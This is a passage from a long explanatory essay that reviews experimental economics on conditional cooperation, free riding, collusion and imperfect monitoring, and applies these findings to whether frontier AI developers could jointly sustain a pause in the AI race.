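Of the 134 people who were conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, 93 percent were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game. That is only 14 percentage points higher than the 79 percent for the whole sample, so knowing how someone had played the prisoner's dilemma added little to the prediction.

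The selfish type was much less consistent. Of the 78 people who were selfish in the prisoner's dilemma, only 27 were free riders in the public goods game, while 44 were conditional cooperators. Overall, 34 percent of the 232 people were selfish in the prisoner's dilemma and 14 percent were free riders in the public goods game.

A finer classification explains part of the gap. It separates strong conditional cooperators, who match the others almost one for one, from weak ones, who also give more when others do but raise their giving by much less. Almost 80 percent of the strong group also cooperated conditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with half of the weak group. Some of the weak group may be selfish people who give a little when they can choose any amount from 0 to 20, but give nothing when they must choose between everything and nothing.

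The evidence on whether people's types are stable over time is divided. In Zurich, participants filled in a hypothetical table after the experiment, and it was almost identical to the paid one, though only a short time had passed. Schäffer and colleagues cite two studies that found types to be stable, including one by Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012). They also cite a dissenting paper by Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2019), *The Stability of Conditional Cooperation: Egoism Trumps Reciprocity in Social Dilemmas*.

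### Are conditional cooperators confused?

In *Cooperation in public-goods experiments*, Andreoni (1995) had already asked whether people cooperate in these games out of kindness or confusion. Confusion is a particular concern with the strategy method, because participants who see a table with 21 rows may assume their answers ought to differ from row to row. Someone unsure what to enter could copy the number at the start of each row, and would then look like a perfect conditional cooperator.

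*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) tested this by having people play with computers. Nobody else gained from their contributions, so they had no one to reciprocate with or be fair to. About half of the participants were still classified as conditional cooperators, a similar share to that in Zurich.

Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) took the objection further in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, arguing that the strategy method cannot safely separate confusion from a desire for fair outcomes. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) varied whether players could see their own earnings and whether they could respond to what their groupmates gave. Contributions fell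 most when players could see their earnings, as one would expect if they were learning that contributing lost them money. Most participants also showed confusion when playing with computers, and more than half said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

Some participants in the Zurich experiment may have been confused, even though all of them had passed the ten control questions. The 13 free riders entered zero in every row of the table, yet their unconditional contributions averaged 2 tokens. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that a selfish player might contribute in the hope that the fourth player is a conditional cooperator and will respond, but doing so would lose more than it gained. Raising one's unconditional contribution from 0 to 20 costs 12 tokens and raises the average of the three by about 7. A fourth player who matches that average puts in about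 7 more tokens, which return only 2.8. The free riders who contributed either misjudged this or had some motive that their tables did not show.

Two groups of researchers have tried to show that confusion does not explain why people match others' contributions. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. If people matched because they were confused about this, the information should have reduced matching. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on the contribution tables, or on contributions and beliefs in a repeated game.

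Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required participants to answer every question in a quiz correctly before starting the experiments in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Afterwards, only 2.5 percent misunderstood the game in one experiment and 4 percent in another. In one of two critical replies, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) pointed out that the experiments had no comparison group with the shorter instructions of earlier studies, so they could not show that the longer quiz had removed the confusion.

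Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, raised a more damaging objection to how Wang and colleagues tested understanding. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others had contributed 30 in total (the correct answer is nothing). Burton-Chellew and colleagues had asked whether the amount that maximises a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute (the correct answer is no). Anyone who fully understands the game should get both right, but 74 percent of the participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment got Burton-Chellew's question wrong. Strømland and colleagues think that some people believe their own contribution can influence what the others give in the same round. Participants in that experiment also contributed more when computer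 groupmates contributed more.

Wang and colleagues regard the second question as not directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. They also found no significant link between wrong answers to it and people's types, but with 72 participants they could easily have missed one. Strømland and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,042 participants by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017). About 40 percent got a question like Wang and colleagues' wrong, even after passing a quiz, and the mix of types differed substantially between those who understood and those who did not. Wang and colleagues reply that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for designing experiments, but it does not help determine how much of the matching in existing ones was deliberate.

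Contribution tables alone cannot show how many people are conditional cooperators. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) classify 38.8 percent of participants as strong conditional cooperators, but someone who merely copied the number at the start of each row would be classified the same way. The prisoner's dilemma is more informative because it requires far fewer decisions and leaves less room for confusion. Even in that game, 58 percent of Eichenseer and Moser's participants cooperated conditionally.

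The finding that people contribute more when others do is therefore secure, since it appears in many samples, but their motive is less certain. A reasonable guess is that half of people would still match others' contributions once they understood what it cost them, though the true share could well be lower. Estimates near 80 percent are probably too high. The motive matters for predictions because people who match out of confusion, unlike those who prefer to reciprocate, are likely to stop once they work out the payoffs.

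### Four random draws

The share of free riders matters because a group's cooperation depends on who is in it. Gächter (2007) argues that conditional cooperators who know they are among other cooperators should be able to keep cooperation high, but will shirk if the others do. One free rider in a group of four may be enough to start a decline.

If 30 percent of people are free riders, the probability that four random draws contain none is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24. If 20 percent are, it is 0.41. Even the more favourable figure means that most groups of four would contain at least one free rider. The same calculation for the samples above gives very different answers:

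| Sample | Free riders | Chance of none in four draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues, students in Zurich | 30% | 0.25 |
| *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* | 25% | 0.32 |
| Eichenseer and Moser, public goods game | 14% | 0.55 |
| Eichenseer and Moser, same people, prisoner's dilemma | 34% | 0.19 |
| Schäffer and colleagues, unpaid, original criteria | 7% | 0.75 |

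These figures can't tell us the probability that a group of four frontier developers includes no free rider, because developers are not a random sample of the population. A company reaches the frontier by raising money and training models at least as fast as its rivals. A company whose leaders readily waited for others might have fallen behind and left the frontier. That would make free riders more common among frontier developers than among students. But if Amodei is right that careful companies attract staff and customers, selection could also make free riders less common.

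The calculation also assumes that each draw is independent. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, answer to similar investors and watch one another closely, so their attitudes to restraint may well be similar. If all four were always the same type, a 30 percent share of free riders would mean a 70 percent chance of no free riders and a 30 percent chance of four. With independent draws, the chance of four is below 1 percent. Similarity between developers therefore makes both full cooperation and complete failure more likely.

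With so few companies, it would be more informative to ask each one to fill in its own table showing what it would do if none, one, two or all three of its rivals verifiably paused. But the students in Zurich knew that a die roll could bind them to any row they filled in, and nothing comparable would bind a developer to its answers.

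## Why cooperation declines when the game is repeated

In most public goods experiments, players start by contributing a little under half of what they have and give less as the rounds go by. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West pooled 237 published games with 17,940 participants. On average, players gave 49 percent in the first round and 2.4 percentage points less each round after that. A player with 20 tokens would therefore give about 10 in round one and 5.5 in round ten.

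Contributions fell more steeply in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), which used the four-player game with 20 tokens described earlier. Participants gave about 8 tokens in the first round and roughly 0.64 fewer each round after that, reaching about 2 by round ten. Contributions declined in all six sessions.

Economists disagree about why contributions fall. Some think conditional cooperators give less and less because each only partly matches what the others give. Others think players gradually learn that contributing costs them money. If the first explanation is right, contributions would fall even among people who understood the game perfectly from the start.

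### A small shortfall, repeated

Suppose four players each give 10 tokens in round one, and in every later round each gives 90 percent of what the other three gave on average in the round before. They give 9 tokens in round two, 8.1 in round three, and about 3.9 in round ten. Contributions fall even though none of the players is a free rider, because the 10 percent shortfall compounds each round.

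If a free rider replaces one of the four, the other three still give 10 in the first round, but each sees the others give 10, 10 and 0. That averages 6.7, so in the second round they each give 90 percent of it, which is 6. After seeing 6, 6 and 0, they give 3.6 in the third round, and in the fourth they give 2.2.

| Tokens given by each cooperator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
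|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players who match 90 percent | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Three who match 90 percent, one free rider | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Three who match fully, one free rider | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Four players who match fully | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In these examples, one free rider does more harm than a 10 percent shortfall. But the 10 percent figure is arbitrary, and real people may fall much further short.

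### Predicting each person's contributions

Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 students in Zurich each fill in the usual contribution table and also play ten ordinary rounds, with reshuffled groups each time. In every round, the students wrote down what they expected the others to give, and they earned a small bonus for accurate guesses. The mix of types was close to that in the earlier Zurich experiment.

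The researchers could predict each contribution from the student's table and the average the student expected from the others. If a student's table lists 6 tokens for when the others average 10, and the student expects an average of 10 this round, the prediction is 6.

Students revised their expectations gradually. A new expectation was roughly 0.57 times the old one plus 0.42 times what the others had just given. A student who expected the others to give 10 tokens and saw them give 6 would expect a little over 8 the next time, so students stayed too optimistic for a while.

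The students also gave more than their tables implied. Fischbacher and Gächter left out the 10 percent whose tables fitted no clear type and found that the rest gave about halfway between the amount in their table and the amount they expected others to give. The student in the example would give about 8 tokens instead of 6. The tables predicted behaviour better in the second half of the game than in the first.

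The researchers then ran simulations to see which part of this causes the decline. They kept the real groupings and first-round contributions but changed the assumptions about the players. When simulated players formed expectations as the students had, but contributed exactly as much as they expected others to, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. When the players instead followed the students' own tables, contributions fell, closely matching the real decline.

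Expectations therefore fall because contributions fall. People do not become more pessimistic just because the game goes on, or at least not by enough to matter. They also revise their expectations gradually, which slows the decline. When simulated players expected the others to repeat their last contributions exactly, contributions fell much faster than in the real sessions. In the first example above, the four players would still give 6.8 tokens in round ten, instead of 3.9, if they moved their expectations only 42 percent of the way towards what they had just seen.

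When Fischbacher and Gächter removed free riders from their simulation by giving every player the same average contribution table, contributions fell almost as they had before. They still fell because the average table prescribes about 1 token plus 0.425 tokens for every token the others give on average. A player who expects the others to average 8 tokens therefore gives only 4.4, which is 45 percent less. Differences between people mattered only near the end, when contributions in the simulation with identical players levelled off while those of real players kept falling.

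### Learning that contributing costs money

This explanation assumes that the tables measure what people want, but some of the people who filled them in may have misunderstood the payoffs. Burton-Chellew and West think that people contribute mainly because they are confused, and that contributions fall as people come to understand the payoffs.

They test this by asking how easily players could learn from their own earnings. In the standard game, a player's own choice can change their earnings by up to 12 tokens, and the other three players' choices can change them by up to 24, so the player controls a third of the possible range. With 12 players and the same return, that share falls to 12 percent. The smaller the share, the harder it is for players to see from their earnings that contributing costs them tokens.

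The researchers first tested whether people can learn this way. Participants put virtual money into a "black box" and saw what came back, without being told that other people affected the result. Players who controlled 43 percent of their range cut their contributions from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. Players who controlled 11 or 12 percent ended at just over 50 percent, so on average they had learned nothing. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports a similar experiment, in which participants learned to give less even in groups with computers that played at random.

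Across the 237 published games, contributions also fell faster when players controlled a larger share of their own earnings. This pattern does not by itself show why contributions fell, because players control a larger share when the return on a contribution is lower. A lower return makes contributing more expensive, and a conditional cooperator who understands the game might respond to that cost.

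Two other results from Burton-Chellew and West are harder to explain unless some players were confused. First, contributions generally fell faster when players could see what their groupmates earned, although anyone who fully understands the game already knows that those who give less earn more. Players who understood this might still have resented the unfairness more when they saw the earnings. Second, in ten games each token contributed returned more than one token to the contributor, so both selfish and generous players should have given everything. Yet players gave only 66 percent on average in the first round, and they moved towards full contributions faster where they had more control over their earnings.

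Learning probably explains some of the decline, then, but there is reason to doubt that it explains all of it. In half of Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions, students filled in the table after the ten rounds instead of before. If playing had taught them to keep their money, these tables should have been more selfish, but they did not differ significantly from the tables filled in before play. People may learn to give less without understanding why, though, and that kind of learning might not affect how they fill in a table. Andreozzi and colleagues also argue that changing beliefs alone cannot explain the decline.

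The restart effect is another reason to doubt that learning alone explains the decline. In 1988, James Andreoni found that after contributions had declined, they recovered when he restarted the game. Players who had learned that contributing loses money should not forget it when a new game starts. Conditional cooperators may take a restart as a sign that others will try cooperating again. But selfish players also have a reason to contribute again, since others could reciprocate in the new rounds, so the effect doesn't establish that people are kind. Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, attributes it to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. Part of his evidence comes from games in which people played with computers programmed to replicate human decisions, so contributing helped no other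 person.

### Cooperating until the end is near

Contributions may also fall because selfish players stop cooperating near the end, as the free riders whom Gächter and Thöni grouped together did.

This cannot be the main cause in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment. They reshuffled anonymous groups every round, and the chance that the same four people would meet again was under 3 percent. Contributions also fell from the early rounds onwards. Still, Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students gave more than their tables implied because they hoped to raise the other participants' expectations.

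If some players cooperate for the sake of later rounds, a higher chance of another round should produce more cooperation. Experimenters can test this by letting a random draw decide after each round whether the game continues. Players know the odds but can't tell in advance which round will be the last. With a 90 percent chance of another round, a game lasts ten rounds on average.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reanalysed 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of the experiments, each game ended at random; in the rest, it lasted one round. Participants played many games in succession, usually with a new partner each time. To compare the studies, the survey rescales the payoffs so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 1 plus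 some extra gain (the "greed" of the first section), and a lone cooperator loses some amount (the "fear").

When the extra gain and the loss are both 0.5, the survey's statistical model predicts the following rates of cooperation in the first round of a game:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
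| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners respond only weakly to the odds. With experience, cooperation grows where another round is likely and shrinks where it is unlikely.

Cooperation can be worthwhile only if another round is likely enough. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects for good. If *d* is the chance of another round, cooperating earns you 1 + *d* + *d*² + ..., or 1/(1 − *d*). Defecting earns you 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if *d* is one third or more. If defecting earns you *g* more than cooperating in the first round, the minimum *d* is *g*/(1 + *g*).

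Across the experiments, 49 percent of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game when the chance of another round was above this minimum, compared with 14 percent when it was below. But exceeding the minimum is often not enough, because the formula leaves out what you lose if your partner defects from the start. In one experiment, with a 75 percent chance of another round, a lone cooperator lost 8. Cooperating was worth the risk only if you thought your partner was at least 80 percent likely to cooperate, and cooperation was very low. In another, with an 87.5 percent chance of another round and a loss of only one third, it was worth the risk if you thought your partner was at least about 5 percent likely to cooperate, and cooperation was very high. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation is high only when conditions strongly favour it.

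Luck also affects whether players cooperate. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a game if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely if the previous game had happened to last 15 rounds instead of five.

### When everyone knows the last round

The textbook argument predicts that selfish players will defect from the start if they know when the game will end. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people cooperated more in games with a random ending than in those of a fixed length. But Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a public goods experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which contributions were no higher with a random ending, although they fell less between the first round and the last.

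Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to defect sooner when they play game after game of fixed length. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five of them and ran a new one in which participants played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. They found two overlapping kinds of learning. Many people at first switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, then gradually settle on a simpler plan: cooperate until a certain round as long as the partner does, then defect. This can increase cooperation for a while, but once people follow such plans, the round in which they first defect gradually gets earlier.

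Cooperation declines when the game is repeated because each player wants to defect just before the other does. If you expect your partner to defect in round seven, you do best to cooperate through round five and defect in round six. Your partner may learn the same lesson and defect in round five of the next game.

In practice, cooperation unravels slowly. In the eight-round game with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, defection spread backwards from the last round as people gained experience, but nearly 90 percent still cooperated in the first round by the end of the session. Embrey and colleagues also found that longer games produce more cooperation mainly because people have more to gain from cooperating, not because they have trouble reasoning back from a distant ending.

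Players seem to anticipate how their partners' behaviour will change. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they expected their partners to do. The answers were generally accurate, and participants expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a fixed length than in games without one.

### A finish line in the AI race

The AI race resembles a repeated game with a random ending, but a developer that expects a decisive lead has less future cooperation to lose by defecting.

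In the game where benefits add up, each of the four developers from the first section gets 7 per round if all four pause. A developer that races while the others pause gets 9 in that round, and nothing in later rounds if the others then stop pausing for good. By the same calculation as before, pausing is the better choice if the chance of another round is above 22 percent.

Now suppose that one developer believes racing this round would also win it a lead worth 20, which its rivals could never take back. Racing is then worth 29, and pausing is better only if the chance of another round is above 76 percent. If the developer puts that chance at 90 percent, pausing is worth 70 and it should still pause. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the race will be decided this round, pausing is worth only 14. Believing in a decisive lead therefore makes racing more tempting and reduces the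 number of future rounds in which the developer expects rivals could punish it for racing.

The belief does not need to be correct, and the other three do not need to share it. If they suspect the leader will break away next year, they have a reason to end their own pauses this year, like the players who defect one round before their partners.

The laboratory evidence for this is weaker than the arithmetic, because developers will run this race only once. In the experiments, people needed several games before the chance of another round much affected their choices, and many more before defection spread from a known last round to earlier ones. Inexperienced players often cooperated when purely selfish reasoning would have led them to defect. But a company's leaders have far more time than a student to work through that reasoning in advance, and far more money at stake. The arithmetic also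 assumes that winning is safe. If a developer expects the winner to suffer the same disaster as everyone else, the prize of 20 gives it no reason to race.

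## How the number of rivals affects cooperation

Economists have studied the effect of the number of rivals mostly in experimental oligopolies, laboratory markets with only a few sellers. Each participant runs a firm and chooses how much to produce or what price to charge. The firms earn most as a group if they all limit output or keep prices high, but each can earn more by producing more or charging less than the others. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms restrain competition without an explicit agreement. The number of firms interests antitrust authorities because every merger reduces it, though Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, complains that these authorities have neglected the experimental evidence.

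In these experiments, two firms often collude to some extent, while four rarely do unless they can talk to each other. But adding firms usually also makes defecting more profitable, and the higher profit from defecting may matter more than the number of firms.

### A market with four sellers

Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, used a typical market in which firms choose quantities. With four firms, each unit sells for 81 minus the total number of units produced, and costs 1 to make. Leaving aside a fixed subsidy, three outcomes serve as benchmarks:

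| | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint profit | 10 | 41 | 400 |
| Nash equilibrium | 16 | 17 | 256 |
| Perfect competition | 20 | 1 | 0 |

When firms produce the quantities that maximize their joint profit, each could earn more by changing only its own output, which no firm can do in the Nash equilibrium. For example, if its three rivals make 10 units each, a firm earns the most, 625, by making 25 units. Each rival's profit then falls from 400 to 250.

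A firm's best choice here depends on what its rivals do, unlike in the linear public goods game. A firm should produce more when its rivals produce less, so one firm's restraint gives the others a reason to expand.

Researchers compare experiments using an index of collusion that is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the highest joint profit. Four firms making 13 units each would score 0.5. A negative score means the firms competed harder than in the Nash equilibrium.

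### From two firms to five

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) compared markets of two to five firms under the same rules. It found some collusion in two-firm markets, while three-firm markets tended to produce at the Nash level. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive.

Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, computed the index for ten earlier studies, including this one, and ran his own experiment with two, three and four firms. His participants stayed in the same group for 60 rounds and saw each rival's choices and profits. Some groups set prices and others set quantities.

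| Index of collusion | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues, quantities | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Horstmann, prices | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.43 | not tested |
| Horstmann, quantities | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.28 | not tested |
| Hanaki and Masiliūnas, quantities | −0.10 | not tested | −0.80 | not tested |

In every row, two firms collude more than four firms do, but the level of collusion differs so much between rows that no particular number of firms marks the point where collusion stops. For example, four firms setting prices in Horstmann's experiment colluded about as much as two firms in Huck and colleagues' experiment.

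It is less certain that three firms collude more than four. In the three earlier studies that tested both, the average index was 0.04 with three firms and 0.05 with four. In Horstmann's own experiment, the average fell by an estimated 0.14 from three firms to four, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the margin of error ran from a slight rise to a drop of about 0.33. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, later reported that collusion falls from three firms to four. They had 368 participants, 72 more than the thesis, which may be why they could detect the difference. A drop from three to four therefore seems likely, though it is probably smaller than the drop from two to three.

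More time does not seem to help four firms collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth had participants play 1,200 rounds. Pairs gradually became more collusive, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and their average output always stayed above the Nash level.

Imitation may be one reason cooperation falls as the number of rivals grows. When all firms sell at the same price and that price exceeds the cost, the firm that produces most earns most. If the others copy it, output rises and everyone's profit falls. *24* reports an experiment in which groups of two, three and four firms set prices. Collusion also fell there as the number of firms rose, and a simple model of imitation fitted the results.

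### Is it the number or the incentive?

In a standard market, adding firms also changes the payoffs. Before the researchers rescale the payoffs in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's market, two firms earn 800 each when both maximize joint profit. A firm that defects earns 900, a gain of 12.5 percent. With four firms, defecting raises a firm's profit from 400 to 625, a gain of 56 percent.

The index can also be misleading. Participants could choose any output from 0 to 50, so people choosing at random would average 25 units. The Nash equilibrium is about 27 units per firm in a two-firm market and 16 in a four-firm market. Random choices would therefore score 0.25 with two firms and −1.5 with four, even though nobody was trying to collude or compete.

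Hanaki and Masiliūnas removed both problems by making each firm's price depend on the average output of its rivals instead of their total output. The benchmarks and the gain from defecting were then the same for two, three and four firms. The index was 0.05, 0.02 and 0.00 respectively, with no significant differences. Members of smaller groups more often chose very low or very high output.

This is good evidence that incentives explain much of the usual effect. But even the pairs in this version hardly colluded, so there was little cooperation for a third or fourth firm to disrupt. We can't tell from this experiment whether extra rivals would endanger cooperation that was already working.

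### Larger groups in public goods games

Hanaki and Masiliūnas describe a 1988 public goods experiment by Isaac and Walker in which contributions also fell when groups grew from four players to ten. Contributions did not fall when the researchers held the marginal per capita return constant.

If each contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group regardless of group size, each player's return from it falls from 0.4 with four players to 0.16 with ten, and the contributor's net loss rises from 0.6 to 0.84. To keep the return at 0.4 with ten players, the experimenter has to make each token worth 4 to the group.

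A larger group is more likely to include a free rider, but each free rider lowers the average contribution less. In the earlier example, with one free rider and three players who match 90 percent, each cooperator's contribution fell from 10 tokens to 2.2 by the fourth round. With one free rider and nine such players, it falls only to 5.1.

The public goods evidence is mixed. Hanaki and Masiliūnas also cite Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015) as finding that smaller groups sustain cooperation better. Still, the evidence suggests checking how an additional player changes the payoffs before assuming that cooperation will get harder.

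### When the firms can talk

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared markets in which firms could discuss prices with markets in which they could not. Production cost nothing, and each of 300 simulated buyers bought one unit from the cheapest firm if its price was 100 or less. A firm that undercut its rivals by 1 therefore took the whole market for that round.

Groups of two, four, six or eight firms first played 29 rounds without communicating. They then played 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices, but their agreements were not binding.

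| | 2 firms | 4 firms | 6 firms | 8 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average selling price in silence | 50.4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Average selling price with talk | 93.5 | 81.3 | 65.0 | 55.2 |
| Average length of agreements to charge 100, in rounds | 10.8 | 16.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Chance of returning to 100 in the next round after falling below 99 | 19% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

Talking raised prices in all 24 markets. Prices were slightly higher with eight firms that could talk than with two that could not. The increase from talking was largest with four firms, at 75, compared with 43 with two firms and 54 with eight. It was smaller with two firms because they already colluded without talking, and smaller with eight because they found it harder to keep prices up even when they could talk. The peak at four is tentative because there were only six markets of each size, and the difference between two and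 four firms just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Larger groups found it especially hard to repair an agreement. When the lowest price in an eight-firm market fell below 99, it returned to 100 in the next round only 1 percent of the time, even though the firms could still talk.

Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order for some four-firm markets, letting firms talk in the first part but not the second. These firms kept prices at 67 on average after the chat closed, compared with 6 for firms that had never talked. Results varied widely between markets. Practice alone can't explain the difference, because four-firm groups that played both parts in silence ended with an average price below 6. Firms seem to find it easier to keep cooperating once they have agreed on what to do.

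Evidence from real cartels also suggests that communication helps larger groups collude. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that prosecuted cartels had six members on average, and often more. In laboratory experiments, firms that can't communicate rarely collude in groups that large. However, prosecuted cartels are not a representative sample, because two firms that can keep prices high without communicating have little reason to form an illegal cartel and so may never appear in court records.

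### Unequal firms and lasting leads

Most of these experiments used identical firms, but Horstmann also tested markets in which one firm had a better product, which gave it 50 percent more profit than each rival in the Nash equilibrium. When firms set prices, the average index fell from 0.61 to 0.33 with three firms and from 0.43 to 0.24 with four. The drop in the price index was statistically significant only with four firms, but the drop in profits was significant in both cases. Horstmann judges the effect about as large as adding a third firm to a market of two.

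He also measured how much the participants in the unequal markets cared about other people's earnings. About 43 percent counted as prosocial and 46 percent as individualistic, but these attitudes did not predict how much they colluded. In a repeated market, collusion may therefore depend more on strategy than on a preference for reciprocating. Davies and Olczak found that the members of real cartels often differed considerably in size, so cartels can also hold together when their members are unequal.

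Fonseca and Normann's market resembles a race in that whoever undercuts the others takes everything. But the firms start level again in the next round, whereas the winner of a technology race may keep its lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, described in the first section, is closer to such a race. Its participants raced in pairs, so it can't show how a third or fourth rival would change their behaviour.

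### How many developers a pause needs

There are four or five leading AI developers, depending on which ones you count, and they are unequal. The laboratory evidence suggests that such a group would find it hard to hold back without talking to each other. Talking might help a great deal, but the antitrust suit shows that it carries a legal risk.

Experimental markets could underestimate how well AI developers would cooperate on a pause. The temptation to break a pause is similar to the temptation to break a price-fixing agreement, because whoever does so profits from the others' restraint. But price-fixing harms buyers, while a pause is meant to protect people outside the industry. A developer's staff may want a pause to hold because they believe it protects people, and cartel members have no such reason to keep prices high.

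Whether an additional developer makes a pause harder to sustain depends on how it changes the payoffs. The table gives the lowest chance of another round at which a selfish developer would keep pausing, assuming that if anyone races, everyone races from then on. The first two rows use the game from the first section, in which pausing costs a developer 5 per round. In the first row, each developer creates a separate danger, so each pause is worth 3 to each developer, however many there are. In the second, the total danger costs each developer 12, and each pause removes an equal share of it. The last row gives the same calculation for firms in Fonseca and Normann's market.

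| | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pause is worth 3 to everyone | 33% | 22% | 17% | 10% |
| Each pause removes an equal share of a danger of 12 | 13% | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Keeping prices high | 67% | 75% | 80% | 88% |

In the first row, pausing is easier to sustain when there are more developers, because each has more to lose if the pause collapses. In the second row, racing becomes more tempting as the number of developers grows, because a developer's own pause does less to protect it.

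If a single racer can cause the whole disaster, each additional developer adds another chance that the pause might fail. In that version of the game, a developer with three rivals needs to be about 75 percent sure that each will pause for pausing to be worthwhile. With four rivals it needs to be 80 percent sure of each, and with seven, 88 percent.

How many rivals matter also depends on how long the pause lasts. At its present pace, a company three months behind the leaders couldn't catch up during a six-week pause, but it could pass them during a six-month one. A short pause might therefore need only the companies closest to the front to join. If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead, a year-long pause would probably need the Chinese developers as well.

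## Cooperation when rivals' actions are seen imperfectly

In most of the experiments described so far, players learned exactly what the others had done, but companies rarely know this about their rivals. Economists use the term "imperfect monitoring" for situations where players see only a noisy or partial signal of what others did. This can damage cooperation because players may stop cooperating over a defection that never happened, and real defections may go unpunished.

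A signal can be public or private. A market price is public, since every firm sees the same number and knows that the others see it too. A rumour about a rival's secret discount is private, because a firm that hears it doesn't know what the others have heard. Sometimes the signal is accurate but the action didn't turn out as intended. A supplier who meant to deliver on time may be late because a lorry broke down. The customer sees correctly that the goods are late, but can't tell whether the supplier tried to deliver them on time.

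### Price wars without a cheat

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not how much each rival produces. The price depends on both the members' output and demand, which varies at random.

In the four-seller market from the previous section, the price is 41 if each firm makes 10 units. If one firm secretly makes 25, the price falls to 26. Demand in that market never changes, so the other firms would know that someone had cheated. If a drop in demand could also lower the price by 15, they couldn't tell whether a price of 26 came from cheating or from weak demand.

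The firms in the model deal with this by choosing a threshold price and keeping output low as long as the price stays above it. When the price falls below it, they all raise output to the Nash level for a fixed number of periods, which lowers everyone's profits, and then return to low output. If the plan works, nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but have to raise output anyway, because if they excused low prices, each could produce more and blame demand.

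A harsh response to bad signals can waste most of the gains from cooperation. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, calculate the loss for two players who have a 90 percent chance of another round and see signals that are wrong 10 percent of the time. Suppose both stop cooperating for good after the first bad signal about either of them. Even if neither defects first, each round carries a 19 percent chance of a false alarm, and on average the players get only 37 percent of the gains from full cooperation.

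Evidence from a real cartel fits the model only partly. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reviews research on an American railroad cartel of the 1880s, which alternated between cooperation and price wars. Ellison (1994) found that the railroads came close to monopoly behaviour when they cooperated. But he estimated that the threat of price wars was too weak to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts, which the model does not predict.

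### How much noise cooperation can survive

Aoyagi and Fréchette also ran an experiment in Ohio in which 204 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 90 percent chance of another round after each one. After each round, both players saw the same number instead of each other's choices. The number tended to be higher when they had cooperated, but the researchers added random noise to it.

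The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0 means both players always defect and 1 means both always cooperate. The middle column gives the most that selfish players could earn in a symmetric equilibrium.

| Noise in the signal | Theoretical maximum | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Low | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.49 | 0.70 |
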